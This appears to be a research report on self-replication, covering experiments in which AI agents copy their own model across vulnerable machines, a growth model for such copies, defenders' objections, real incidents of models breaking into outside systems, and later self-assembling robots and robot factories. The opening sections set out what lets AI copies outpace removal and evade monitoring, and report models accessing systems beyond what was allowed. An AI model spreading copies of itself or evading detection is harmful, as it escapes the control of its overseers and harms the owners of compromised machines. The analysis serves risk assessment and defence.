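### Growth or extinction

Whether a population of copies grows or dies out depends on four quantities:

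- p, the chance that an attempt on a suitable machine produces a working copy
- s, the share of the machines it tries that are suitable, meaning reachable, weakly protected, able to run a copy and not already occupied
- a, the time each attempt takes
- L, the average time a copy runs before somebody removes it

A copy makes L / a attempts in its lifetime, and a fraction p × s of them succeed. The average number of new copies that each copy leaves behind is therefore

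R = p × s × L / a

If R is above 1, the population grows, and if it is below 1, the population dies out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases. When R is above 1, the doubling time is

T = 0.693 / (p × s / a − 1 / L)

**A population that grows.** Suppose p is 33 per cent, as for Qwen3.6-27B, one machine in 20 is suitable, and a copy lasts ten days. Suppose also that each attempt takes one hour, the slow end of the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for making a copy. Each copy then makes 240 attempts and produces 0.33 × 0.05 × 240, or about 4, new copies. The population doubles every 2.3 days, and 100 copies become about 790 within a week.

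The population dies out if defenders remove each copy after one day on average and everything else stays the same. Each copy then makes an average of only 24 attempts and leaves an average of 0.4 new copies, so a population of 100 shrinks to one or two after a week.

A shortage of suitable machines can push R below 1, just as fast removal can. If copies last ten days, this happens when fewer than about one machine in 79 is suitable. Even with an R of 4, a population can die out at the start if somebody removes the first copy before it has made another. If removals happen at random, a line started by a single copy has a 1/R chance of dying out, or about 25 per cent.

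As copies occupy more of the suitable machines, s falls. In the growing example, R drops to 1 when copies occupy about three quarters of those machines. The population then stays level if owners only delete the copies, because the cleaned machines can be taken again. If owners also repair the weakness, copies can't retake those machines, and the population eventually dies out.

Fixing flaws works best against a worm that relies on only one. Guan and colleagues' worm could look for a different weakness on each machine and use security advisories published after its model was trained. On three extra machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. To stop such a worm, owners would have to fix many kinds of weakness soon after each became public.

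A model that copies itself slowly has to keep running for a long time. If each attempt takes four and a half days and a third of attempts succeed, the model needs about two weeks on average to make one copy, even if every machine it tries is suitable. Running that long would be difficult on a company's server but may be easy on a TV box that nobody checks.

### What the security experts dispute

In all three studies, the researchers made every target vulnerable and nobody removed the copies. The results therefore provide estimates of p and a but almost no information about s and L, the two quantities that most of the security experts' objections are about.

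The most common objection is that the researchers planted the flaws. Air and colleagues acknowledge that each target had one simple weakness and none of the protections that real systems usually have, and that real web applications rarely expose login details the way theirs did. They answer that AI agents' ability to break into computers is improving independently, and that their main contribution is what happens after the break-in. That describes the experiment fairly, but we still don't know how many suitable machines there are. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into.

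The evidence for a large supply is better for household devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of devices hijacked by criminals), had infected more than 2 million devices. About two thirds were Android TV boxes with no security. Leaving out the login, as Zhou and Freeman did, is therefore less artificial for this type of device than for a company server.

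Guan and colleagues used a "flat" network, in which every machine could reach every other, with no antivirus software, active firewalls or intrusion monitoring. The researchers call this a worst case. In a Q&A about the study, they say that even basic separation between parts of a network would substantially limit the worm. They say the experiment was meant to test whether an agent can reason its way from machine to machine. It shows that an agent can, but not how far the worm would get in a company that protects its network, so 62 per cent in a week is best read as an upper limit for this particular model.

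Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because it needs too much computing power. Watkins is more worried about human attackers who use AI.

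Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that their agents moved the files in several ways, which makes it harder to write a rule that catches them all. The largest model that copied itself in their tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. Their answer holds for data centers that already handle AI models, but it is much weaker for an ordinary office or a home, where a TV box that suddenly sends several gigabytes would stand out to the internet provider.

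The Palisade group also argues that copies spread faster than people can respond, since making one takes at most an hour while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that hour doesn't include the time spent finding a suitable machine. In the example above, where one machine in 20 is suitable, a copy needs about 60 hours on average to make another. The ten-day median is for intrusions in general, many of which are designed to stay hidden, and a copy that fills a GPU and scans the network may be detected sooner.

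Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and it left regular traces that monitoring software could look for. They warn that an attacker could make the worm use the same reasoning to hide itself. They also acknowledge that their worm is slower than traditional ones, which gives defenders more time, though they expect faster hardware to reduce that time.

The Anthropic study drew the sharpest criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the targets had no login. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study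 as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that the experiment does not show self-replication, since the model in charge stayed on its own server. His complaint about the instructions is weaker, because all three studies tested what models can do, not what they are inclined to do, and a criminal who released such a worm would give it the same instruction.

### Outside the laboratory

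As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI agent copying its own model from computer to computer outside a test. Guan and colleagues state that their worm never ran outside its isolated network.

But AI agents have broken into real systems. Common Dreams reported that in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an OpenAI model broke into outside systems without a person directing it. Nobody has reported that the model set up a working copy of itself there. Days after the incident, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to outside organizations' systems during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had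 left the test environment connected.

Nobody had planted weaknesses in those organizations' systems, so the incidents weaken the objection that AI agents can only break into targets made for them. They are less informative about replication, because these were some of the companies' strongest models. The weights of such models are hard to obtain, and running them takes far more hardware than most hijacked machines have.

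Criminals have also started using AI to write malware that spreads in the ordinary way. Virus Bulletin's *The invisible warzone* describes a program called TuxBot, whose comments still contain a language model's reasoning and whose code has mistakes typical of AI-written code. The program doesn't carry a model with it.

The same study shows that several botnets already compete for the same household TV boxes and get into them in the same way. An AI replicator would therefore often find a device occupied. Botnets also face takedowns. The people behind Kimwolf changed its design after each one, for example by adding a hidden backup channel for its commands. Botnets can thus survive for a long time on these devices, but so far human operators have repaired the damage.

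Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, would match GLM-5.2's performance on the full cycle by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, though they call this a rough estimate. As of early December, no known published result shows a small model reaching that level. Qwen3.6-27B, a model within that size limit, copied itself in Palisade's experiment in May, but it was given a named target and ran on a server with an 80-gigabyte GPU. A small model that meets the forecast will have done so on imitation devices without logins. It would still have to run on the devices themselves, at speeds closer to those of the 15 TV boxes.

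### A fixed stock of computers

Copying software creates no new computers, so even a growing population of copies has a maximum size. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman estimated that a botnet of Kimwolf's size, with 2 million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies at 15 devices per copy. Their combined output would equal that of about 40 H100s, a type of data-center GPU. This output estimate may be too high, because it assumes a total of 80,000 tokens per second, while 133,000 copies at the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second each would produce about 52,000.

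If the population doubled every three days, a single copy would need 17 doublings, or about 51 days, to fill all 2 million devices. More copies could then fit in the same memory if the models became more efficient, and the copies could look for other kinds of machine. But once they had filled every machine they could reach, the population could grow only as fast as factories built new computers and people plugged them in.

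## Laboratory machines that build copies of themselves

Since the 1950s, researchers have built machines that assemble copies of themselves, but always from premade parts. The parts range from shaped pieces of plywood to robot modules with their own motors, batteries and computer chips. The best robots have reached roughly Phase A of the NASA plan, in which a robot joins supplied parts into a duplicate and turns it on.

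### Blocks that copy a pattern

The simplest of these machines have no motors. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, designed them in the 1950s with his son Roger, the mathematician. He explained in Scientific American's *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (1959) that they wanted to avoid "prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells" and to find simple bricks that could form a self-reproducing machine.

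In the first version, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, Penrose cut two types of block, A and B, from plywood or vulcanite (a hard rubber) and put them on a track where they could slide but not pass each other. When he shook the track, the loose blocks collided without joining. If he first added an AB pair that was already hooked together, its collisions with the loose blocks made them hook together into more AB pairs. A BA pair produced BA pairs in the same way, so each pair passed on one bit of information, the order of its two blocks. Every new pair could start others, so the copying could continue as long as there were loose blocks and he kept shaking the track.

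A Monash University lecture page shows a later device that also separates from its copy. It starts as a two-part seed, and another part attaches to each side. This opens mechanical switches, and the four-part machine splits down the middle into two machines like the first. But the blocks can only make more of the same pattern. They are closer to crystals, which von Neumann considered a trivial case of self-reproduction, than to his constructor, which could also build other machines.

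Penrose's track kept the blocks in line. In 2005, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on the harder problem of using parts that arrive at random, as molecules do when a cell copies its DNA. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes the small robotic blocks they built, which link to one another with powered hooks. A device made of these blocks in a particular order produced correct copies of itself from randomly arriving blocks, each of which was already a finished robot.

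### Robots that assemble finished modules

In the best-known demonstration, also from 2005, a stack of four cubes at Cornell University built a second stack of four. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005) reports that this took about two and a half minutes. Each cube was about the size of an adult's fist and held a motor, electromagnets and a small processor, according to Science News Explores' *Machine Copy*. A diagonal cut divided each cube into two halves that could swivel. The stack could swivel its cubes and switch its magnets to bend over, pick up a new cube and put it down elsewhere.

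Nobody steered the robot, but people had to keep refilling the two places where it picked up cubes, and the cubes drew power from contacts in the table. The Engineer's *Replicating robots* reports that every cube also came with the complete program for replication, so the robot didn't have to copy any instructions, which is half of von Neumann's scheme. The published sequence shows one copy, and the robot could only copy itself.

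Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built robots from different kinds of parts. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a review, describes a LEGO robot that assembled one working copy of itself from four finished subsystems. It found the subsystems by following lines on the floor, and magnets and shaped blocks held them together. People had already loaded the program into the copy's controller, so this robot didn't copy its instructions either. Another of the group's robots assembled six subsystems.

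The group also described a robot that copies itself without a microprocessor, in *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007). A replicator without a chip doesn't depend on a chip factory. But the robot needed carefully arranged surroundings, so some of the control was built into the floor around it instead of the machine.

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot and building material designed together, so that one stock of parts can become either a structure or more robots. The basic part is an open cube 10 centimetres wide that weighs 65 grams. Its faces contain circuit boards that carry power and data. Other parts provide a battery and microcontroller, elbow and wrist joints, and grippers. The robot moves like an inchworm over a lattice of cubes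 and carries one part at a time. Because it grips the lattice at every step, its position is always exact.

To build another robot, the robot fixes a control cube with a gripper to the lattice and adds parts outward from it. It can't assemble the new robot lying flat and then lift it, because the magnets would hold it down. The gripper can pick up only three of the part types, so the robot has to attach wrists and grippers to those parts before placing them.

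The MIT group built the parts and one complete robot but only simulated the copying, with a central computer planning the work, so it has designed a replicator in detail but not demonstrated one. In this design, copying saves time. A solid cube with 2^N blocks along each side needs 2^(3N) blocks, and a single robot must carry them over distances that grow with 2^N, so the building time grows as 2^(4N). If the robot first makes 2^N robots and they share the work, the time grows only as 2^(3N). For a cube 64 blocks wide, this makes building roughly 64 times faster, before counting the time it takes to make the robots.

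Each robot can build the structure, another robot or a bigger robot, and the planning software decides how many robots to make. In the simulations, more robots always finished the job sooner, but beyond a certain number each one contributed less.

### Scattered parts and a human operator

Hod Lipson, one of the creators of the Cornell cubes, later moved to Columbia University, where his group built robots that grow by taking in loose modules. For *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues used seven identical bars called Truss Links, each 28 centimetres long and weighing 280 grams. A bar can lengthen by about half, and magnets at both ends let it join other bars at almost any angle. Each bar contains motors and a battery, and its materials cost more than $200.

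Six robotic bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. These two combined into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two thirds faster. In another test, a robot dropped a bar with a dead battery and replaced it with one it found. These tests show growth and repair while a person at a keyboard controls the bars.

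Folding into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. The group made 37 attempts, moving and tilting the obstacle and flattening the carpet along the way, while the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars received random commands. The flat shape formed in 44 per cent of them, partly because of where the bars started, but no tetrahedron formed. They still conclude that bars acting at random could grow on their own, given more runs. The six tries are poor evidence for that, because a practised operator was controlling the bars.

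In the test closest to self-replication, a complete robot helped assemble another from other bars. The helper, a tetrahedron with a walking stick, stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a triangle and a star until they closed into a new tetrahedron. After 61 trials to find a suitable set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The new robot was not yet a copy, because it had six bars and the helper had seven, including the walking stick. It would have had to pick up a walking stick of its own and then help assemble another robot, and the group didn't run those steps in sequence.

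In October 2026, the same laboratory reported a full copying sequence. The module in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Budding*, has two triangular halves with motorised joints between them, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a robot that the group calls a trilobite, and five make a seal. For the seal, the sequence was:

1. An operator steers the parent to five spare modules, one after another, using commands to step forward, turn left or turn right. Each module sticks to the parent or to the modules it has already collected.
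2. The five new modules, which are still flat, fold into the shape of a second seal.
3. The two halves of the ten-module robot pull against each other in a programmed movement and come apart.

The parent keeps all its original modules, and the offspring is made entirely of new ones. The operator then drove the offspring through several turns to show that it worked. The group reports one success with each shape and has not yet tested whether the offspring can make a copy.

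The seal's modules lay scattered on the floor, so a person watching the robot had to find each one and guide the robot to approach it and line up with it. The Cornell cubes copied themselves without an operator 21 years earlier, but they always picked up new modules from the same two places, so their program could repeat fixed movements. So far the seal still needs its operator, and Zhang and colleagues at Columbia are working on sensors and software to take over.

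### A printer that makes its own plastic parts

All of these robots assemble parts but don't make them. RepRap, a 3D printer that began as a project at the University of Bath in England, prints many of the parts for another printer, and a person puts them together. Its designers intended the printer to make useful goods for people, who would in return build and maintain more printers.

The RepRap printer is the most successful machine in this section by numbers alone. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimated that about 4,500 existed after two and a half years. If the count started from a single printer, the population doubled about every two and a half months. That growth rate depended on how many people wanted a printer and were willing to assemble one, so it is weak evidence of how fast an unattended machine could copy itself.

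According to the RepRap project's website, the machine can make 70 per cent of itself. The website also says the team has printed electric circuits in experiments and plans to include them in future versions. That does not include the chips, which would also be among the hardest parts to make off Earth. A later version called Snappy can print 73 per cent of itself by volume, because its designer replaced belts and bearings with printed gears and racks.

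The printed share depends heavily on how people measure it. Measuring by volume gives a higher figure than measuring by mass, because plastic frames are bulky while motors are small and heavy. Suppose the printed plastic weighs 1.25 grams per cubic centimetre and everything else averages 4 grams, which is reasonable for a small electric motor. Snappy's 73 per cent by volume would then be only about 46 per cent by mass, the usual measure for a closure ratio. Counting separate parts would give another figure, and leaving out screws would change it again. None of these measures reflects how difficult the missing parts are to make. The printer also starts from plastic that a chemical plant has produced, so even the printed share isn't made from raw material.

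Chirikjian's group started a little closer to raw materials. Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) proposed a network of tools and processes that could together make most of their own components. They made some basic manufacturing tools, an electric motor built largely from raw materials, and a robot arm that handles the same type of modules it is built from. These are separate proofs of principle for parts of the system and don't yet form a machine that can copy itself.

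### Living cells as parts

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, used frog cells instead of manufactured parts. They took genetically unaltered cells from developing frogs and let them form clusters that could swim. When the researchers put loose cells around a cluster, it pushed some of them into a pile, and over several days the pile became a new cluster that could move and gather cells in turn. Organisms normally reproduce by growing and shedding offspring, and nobody had seen whole cells copy themselves in this way before.

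The ability soon died out, so the group used AI to search for parent shapes that would keep it going longer. The result looked like Pac-Man, a ball with a wedge missing. Douglas Blackiston built these parents by hand, and the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* reports that they led to four generations of offspring. That is the longest line any group in this section reports for a replicator that moves under its own power.

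The offspring did not inherit the AI's design, however. The Wyss Institute shows a C-shaped parent next to a ball-shaped offspring. The parent cluster contains no description of the C shape that it could pass on. The supplied parts, frog cells, were also the most complex in these experiments. Each cell already contains an energy supply, the machinery to build proteins and a full set of genes.

### Grading the machines

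Comparing these machines requires some measure of how much of the work they did themselves. Chirikjian developed one with Matthew Moses and other colleagues, based on two questions: how complex are the supplied parts, and how disordered are they? As Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, sets out, the answer to the first is a ratio called the degree of self-replication:

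degree = complexity of the whole system / complexity of a supplied part

If the parts differ, the degree is calculated from the most complex one. A low degree means that most of the work went into making the parts beforehand. Chirikjian estimates that robots so far score in the tens or hundreds, while a bacterium, which starts from small molecules, might score in the millions. A system that dug up raw materials and made everything from them would have the highest degree.

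There is no agreed way to measure complexity. Possible measures include the number of components, the steps or energy needed to make something, and the length of the program that would direct its manufacture. Counting components ignores what they can do together, as when loose gears are assembled into a gearbox.

The second question concerns entropy, a measure of disorder. If the parts can lie in various arrangements with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

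H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When W arrangements of the parts are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ W bits. Parts in a fixed rack have zero entropy because there is only one arrangement. Anything that restricts the parts lowers the entropy, including walls, fences and Penrose's track. Symmetry also helps, because a part that fits either way round can be assembled wrongly in fewer ways.

The Cornell robot is a stack of four identical cubes. If its complexity is the sum of theirs, its degree is 4, however sophisticated each cube is. If each cube had 100 components, a robot that could build the same stack from loose components would have a degree of 400, but it would need finer grippers and better control, and it would have to copy those too. Chirikjian regards this as the basic difficulty of the field: a machine that can use simpler parts is usually more complex itself, so it has more to reproduce.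 Disorder in the Cornell experiment was close to zero because the new cubes always appeared in the same two places.

The Columbia seal has five identical modules, which give it almost the same degree, 5. Its surroundings were much less orderly. Suppose the spare modules can lie anywhere on a floor two metres square, and the parent has to locate each one to within a centimetre and five degrees. Each module has 200 × 200 × 72 possible placements, or 2.88 million, which is about 21 bits. The five together have about 107 bits. Turning a module end to end makes no difference because either end can dock, and this removes one bit per module.

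Both degrees are below the tens or hundreds that Chirikjian mentions, because a plain sum doesn't account for how the modules work together. The seal scores far better on disorder, but this is misleading because a person did the finding and steering. If the grading included a term for a human operator, the Cornell stack would probably score better than the seal. Comparisons of replicators therefore also need to consider who or what controlled them.

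According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of the field, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen* (frame) in 1967 for everything outside a machine that it needs to copy itself, including parts, tools, energy and information. A replicator is more independent if its frame is simpler. Zuse began building an assembly machine based on this idea but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

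Chirikjian suggests that a self-replicating machine should depend on a few supplied parts, because this is more practical and because people could stop the machine by withholding those parts.

### How little of this used AI

Advances in AI have contributed very little to these machines. Penrose's blocks worked by shape alone, and the Cornell stack and the LEGO robot followed programs that people had written. Human operators controlled both recent Columbia systems. The MIT design plans its robots' routes with a standard search method from the 1960s. AI contributed most to the frog-cell clusters, where it chose the shape of the first parent. An automatic search also produced the body plans and controllers for some later versions of the Cornell cubes.

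Better AI could replace the operator of the Columbia seal, since finding and docking with scattered modules is mainly a problem of vision and control. But the seal would still need premade modules. Even Penrose's blocks, the simplest parts in the table, had to be cut from manufactured material, and no group has demonstrated a robot that turns ore into a second robot.

| Machine | Supplied parts | Human help with copying | Generations of copies | Use of AI |
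|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks, 1950s | Shaped blocks on a track | Adding the first pair, shaking the track | No fixed limit while loose blocks last | None |
| LEGO robot, 2003 | Four finished subsystems, including a programmed controller | Setting out the parts and floor lines | 1 | None |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Cubes with motor, magnets, processor and program | Refilling two pick-up points | 1 shown | None; automatic search designed some later versions |
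| RepRap printer, from 2007 | Plastic, motors, chips and metal parts | All of the assembly | About 4,500 printers in two and a half years | None |
| Frog-cell clusters, 2021 | Living cells | Building the first parent, supplying cells | 4 | Chose the first parent's shape |
| MIT lattice robot, 2022 | Cubes with circuits, joints, grippers, battery and controller | Not applicable, as copying was simulated | None in hardware | Standard route planning |
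| Columbia Truss Links, 2024 | Motorised bars with batteries and magnets | Operator at a keyboard | No full copy | None in the physical robots |
| Columbia trilobite and seal, 2026 | Motorised modules with batteries, chips and magnets | Operator steers the parent to every module | 1 for each shape | None |

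## How far robots and AI can run the factories that make robots

People still work at every stage of making a robot, from mining to repair. Machines do most of the work in plants that make huge quantities of one product, but people do much more of it in the final assembly of humanoids, where designs change often and workers handle cables, connectors and thousands of different parts. AI control of robots improved quickly in late 2026, but the best systems still fail too often to take over that assembly.

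### From ore to a finished robot

A robot's parts come from many separate industries, which differ in how much they have automated.

| Stage | What machines typically do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks and drills work at some large open-pit mines | Plan the pit, place explosives, repair machines |
| Refining | Control systems run furnaces and chemical tanks | Watch the process, repair and rebuild the plant |
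| Chips | Carriers move silicon wafers between automatic machines | Maintain and tune the machines, trace defects |
| Magnets | Presses and furnaces turn metal powder into solid magnets | Set up batches, check quality |
| Bearings and gears | Machine tools cut and grind the metal | Change tools, set up new sizes, inspect |
| Motors | Winding machines make standard coils | Handle unusual designs, finish connections |
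| Battery cells | Continuous lines coat, stack and fill the cells | Clear faults, maintain the line |
| Assembly | Automatic stations do selected steps, such as greasing | Fit modules, route cables |
| Testing | Robots run through programmed exercises | Find the cause of failures and fix them |
| Repair | Software reports faults | Replace parts |

Robots use only a small share of what most of these industries produce. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world makes 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, enough for robot production to grow a hundredfold.

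Precise gearboxes called reducers are the main exception. They turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at the joint, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The basic design that Denain and Rivière analysed uses six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of that type a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

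Final assembly takes many workers. The American company Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its humanoid factory, and make 10,000 robots a year there, or 20 per worker. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, or one worker for every 83 to 250 robots. At RoboFab's planned ratio of staff to floor area, those factories would need nearly 800,000 people. They point to economies of scale, which would have to cut staffing by at least 85 per cent to reach their estimate. These figures exclude suppliers' workers.

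Testing is also a large part of the work. The American company Figure puts each humanoid through more than 50 inspection points during assembly and over 80 functional tests at the end, including thousands of cycles of squats, shoulder presses and jogging. In April 2026, just over 80 per cent of its robots passed at the first attempt. The rest needed more work before they could ship, and finding out why a new machine has failed is one of the harder jobs to automate.

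### Robots that build robots

The oldest and best established of these claims concerns Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots that has used its own robots to make others since the early 2000s. Press reports from that time describe the plant making about 50 robots a day and running for up to 30 days without supervision. But people maintain the plant, and its chips, bearings and metal come from outside. Industrial arms suit this work because it involves repeating the same movements on parts that always arrive in the same place. The world makes about 570,000 of these arms a year, according to Denain and Rivière, and at the recent growth rate annual output would take eight years to double. Using robots on the production line has therefore not been enough to make robot production grow quickly.

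In *BotQ*, its March 2025 factory announcement, the humanoid maker Figure promised that humanoids would help build other humanoids that year by assembling key components and carrying goods between stations. The steps it described as already automated used ordinary equipment, such as a grease dispenser for gearboxes and a robot that tests battery cells. Outside suppliers made many of the individual parts. Figure's April 2026 production account covers 150 networked workstations, inspections and yields, but mentions no humanoids working on the line. It lists the uses of the finished robots as research, data collection, housework and developing commercial applications.

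An earlier claim about Figure's robots is a reason to treat such promises with caution. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had spoken of "end-to-end operations" at a BMW car plant, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single Figure robot was doing one limited task.

In February 2025 Apptronik, an American maker of humanoid robots, and Jabil, a contract manufacturer, announced that Jabil would build Apptronik's Apollo robots and use some of them in its own factories. The robots were to do simple jobs such as sorting parts and delivering them to the production line. If they did this at a plant that makes Apollo, they would be helping to build more of themselves, though people would still do most of the assembly.

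Output so far is well below the capacities that companies have announced.

| Producer | Announced capacity or target | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Up to 12,000 a year from the first line | Over 350 by April 2026; 1,000 by early November |
| Tesla | 1 million a year from the first line; 10 million a year later at a second site | No official figure; reportedly several hundred a week in September 2026 |
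| Agility | 10,000 a year | About 150 to 500 a year |
| All humanoid makers | | About 16,000 in 2025 |

Figure showed in April that its line could finish one robot per hour. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November. It had therefore built about 650 robots since April, or roughly 24 a week, about a tenth of the announced capacity. A line that can finish a robot in an hour may spend most of its time idle because parts are late, tests fail or the company has no use for more robots yet.

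Tesla's plans for its humanoid, Optimus, are the most ambitious. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) describes a report that the hands break, suppliers can't keep up and the AI can't handle unfamiliar situations. If the reported "several hundred" a week means 300 to 500, Tesla was making about 2 per cent of what its first line is designed for. In October the company said production had begun but gave no output figure. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a robot has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest supplier sets the pace (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). He expects deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) notes that he repeated this timing in December without saying how many robots "at scale" means.

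Chinese companies made most of the humanoids produced in 2025. They benefit from having suppliers, assemblers and customers in the same industrial areas. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory there takes as little as six to nine months to build, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. World output of humanoids has doubled about every six months since 2022, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. This growth comes from new factories, investment and human workers, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots could multiply by themselves.

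### What AI control of robots achieves now

The strongest result from a working factory is a test by Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids at car plants in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. One AI model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time. DeepMind has not published the number of trials, how long they lasted or whether the robots kept pace with the line. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive is quoted as saying that the model needed a few weeks of extra training and performed only slightly worse after moving to the real line.

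Picking and sorting parts is easier than joining them. For the previous model, from July 2026, Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists a success rate of 89.6 per cent at precise insertion with simple grippers. With a five-fingered hand, a robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. Many assembly jobs are like screwing in a bulb, because a part has to line up with a thread or socket before it will go in. DeepMind says the new model raised success rates by 30 to 100 per cent over an earlier baseline, depending on the task. Even a 100 per cent improvement would raise the success rate for screwing in a bulb to only 72 per cent.

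General-purpose language models, which were not designed for robotics, have recently become good at controlling robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a simulated test of ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could carry only the notes and code it wrote into the test. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

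The task most like factory work was to fit a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all ten times, though so few trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent. All the models struggled with loose or awkward objects. They put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Results on physical robots are lower but rising fast. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models by having them control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts in November 2026, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

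Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines five such benchmarks and finds a similar jump. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Playground warns that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If this pace continued for another year, the success rates in this section would be out of date, but three months is a short period from which to project a trend.

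AI can also reduce the work people do to set up robots. For decades, engineers had to program every movement of an industrial arm, which made automation worthwhile only for long production runs. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could set up a four-legged robot. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed one prompt and approved the model's commands. The model connected to the robot's sensors and wrote its control software. It finished four tasks in under 10 minutes on average. A team of Anthropic employees without robotics experience had needed 181 minutes with the help of an older Claude model, and another team without Claude had needed 361 minutes.

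However, Claude could not make the robot bring a beach ball back to its starting point. The software moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it, but did not correct quickly enough when the ball rolled off course. People using hand controllers could do the task after some practice. The experiment is good evidence that AI can do much of the programming for a robot that already walks and balances by itself, but weak evidence about handling parts in a factory.

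Teaching robots new skills still takes human labor in many systems. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator explains that a person typically operates the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model learns it. Once one robot has learned the skill, though, its owner can copy the software to every robot of the same type.

### Why 96 per cent is not enough

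A success rate of 96 per cent would be far too low for assembling a robot unless something caught and corrected the failures. If each step succeeds with probability p and one uncorrected failure spoils the product, the chance of completing n steps is

P = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 96 per cent of steps would complete ten steps in a row 66 per cent of the time, 100 steps 1.7 per cent of the time, and 300 steps about once in 200,000 attempts. To complete 300 steps in 80 per cent of attempts, close to Figure's first-pass rate, it would need to succeed at 99.93 per cent of steps.

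This calculation may understate the reliability of the Mercedes-Benz robots, because DeepMind's figure is a success rate per task, and one task may have included several brackets. If a task meant packing ten brackets, the success rate per bracket would be about 99.6 per cent. Even then, only about 29 per cent of 300-step jobs would succeed.

Factories get around this by checking the work as they go. Suppose a robot notices a share c of its failures and tries again each time with the same chance of success. The chance that it eventually gets a step right is then

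q = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

and the chance of finishing all n steps is qⁿ. The table uses 96 per cent for p.

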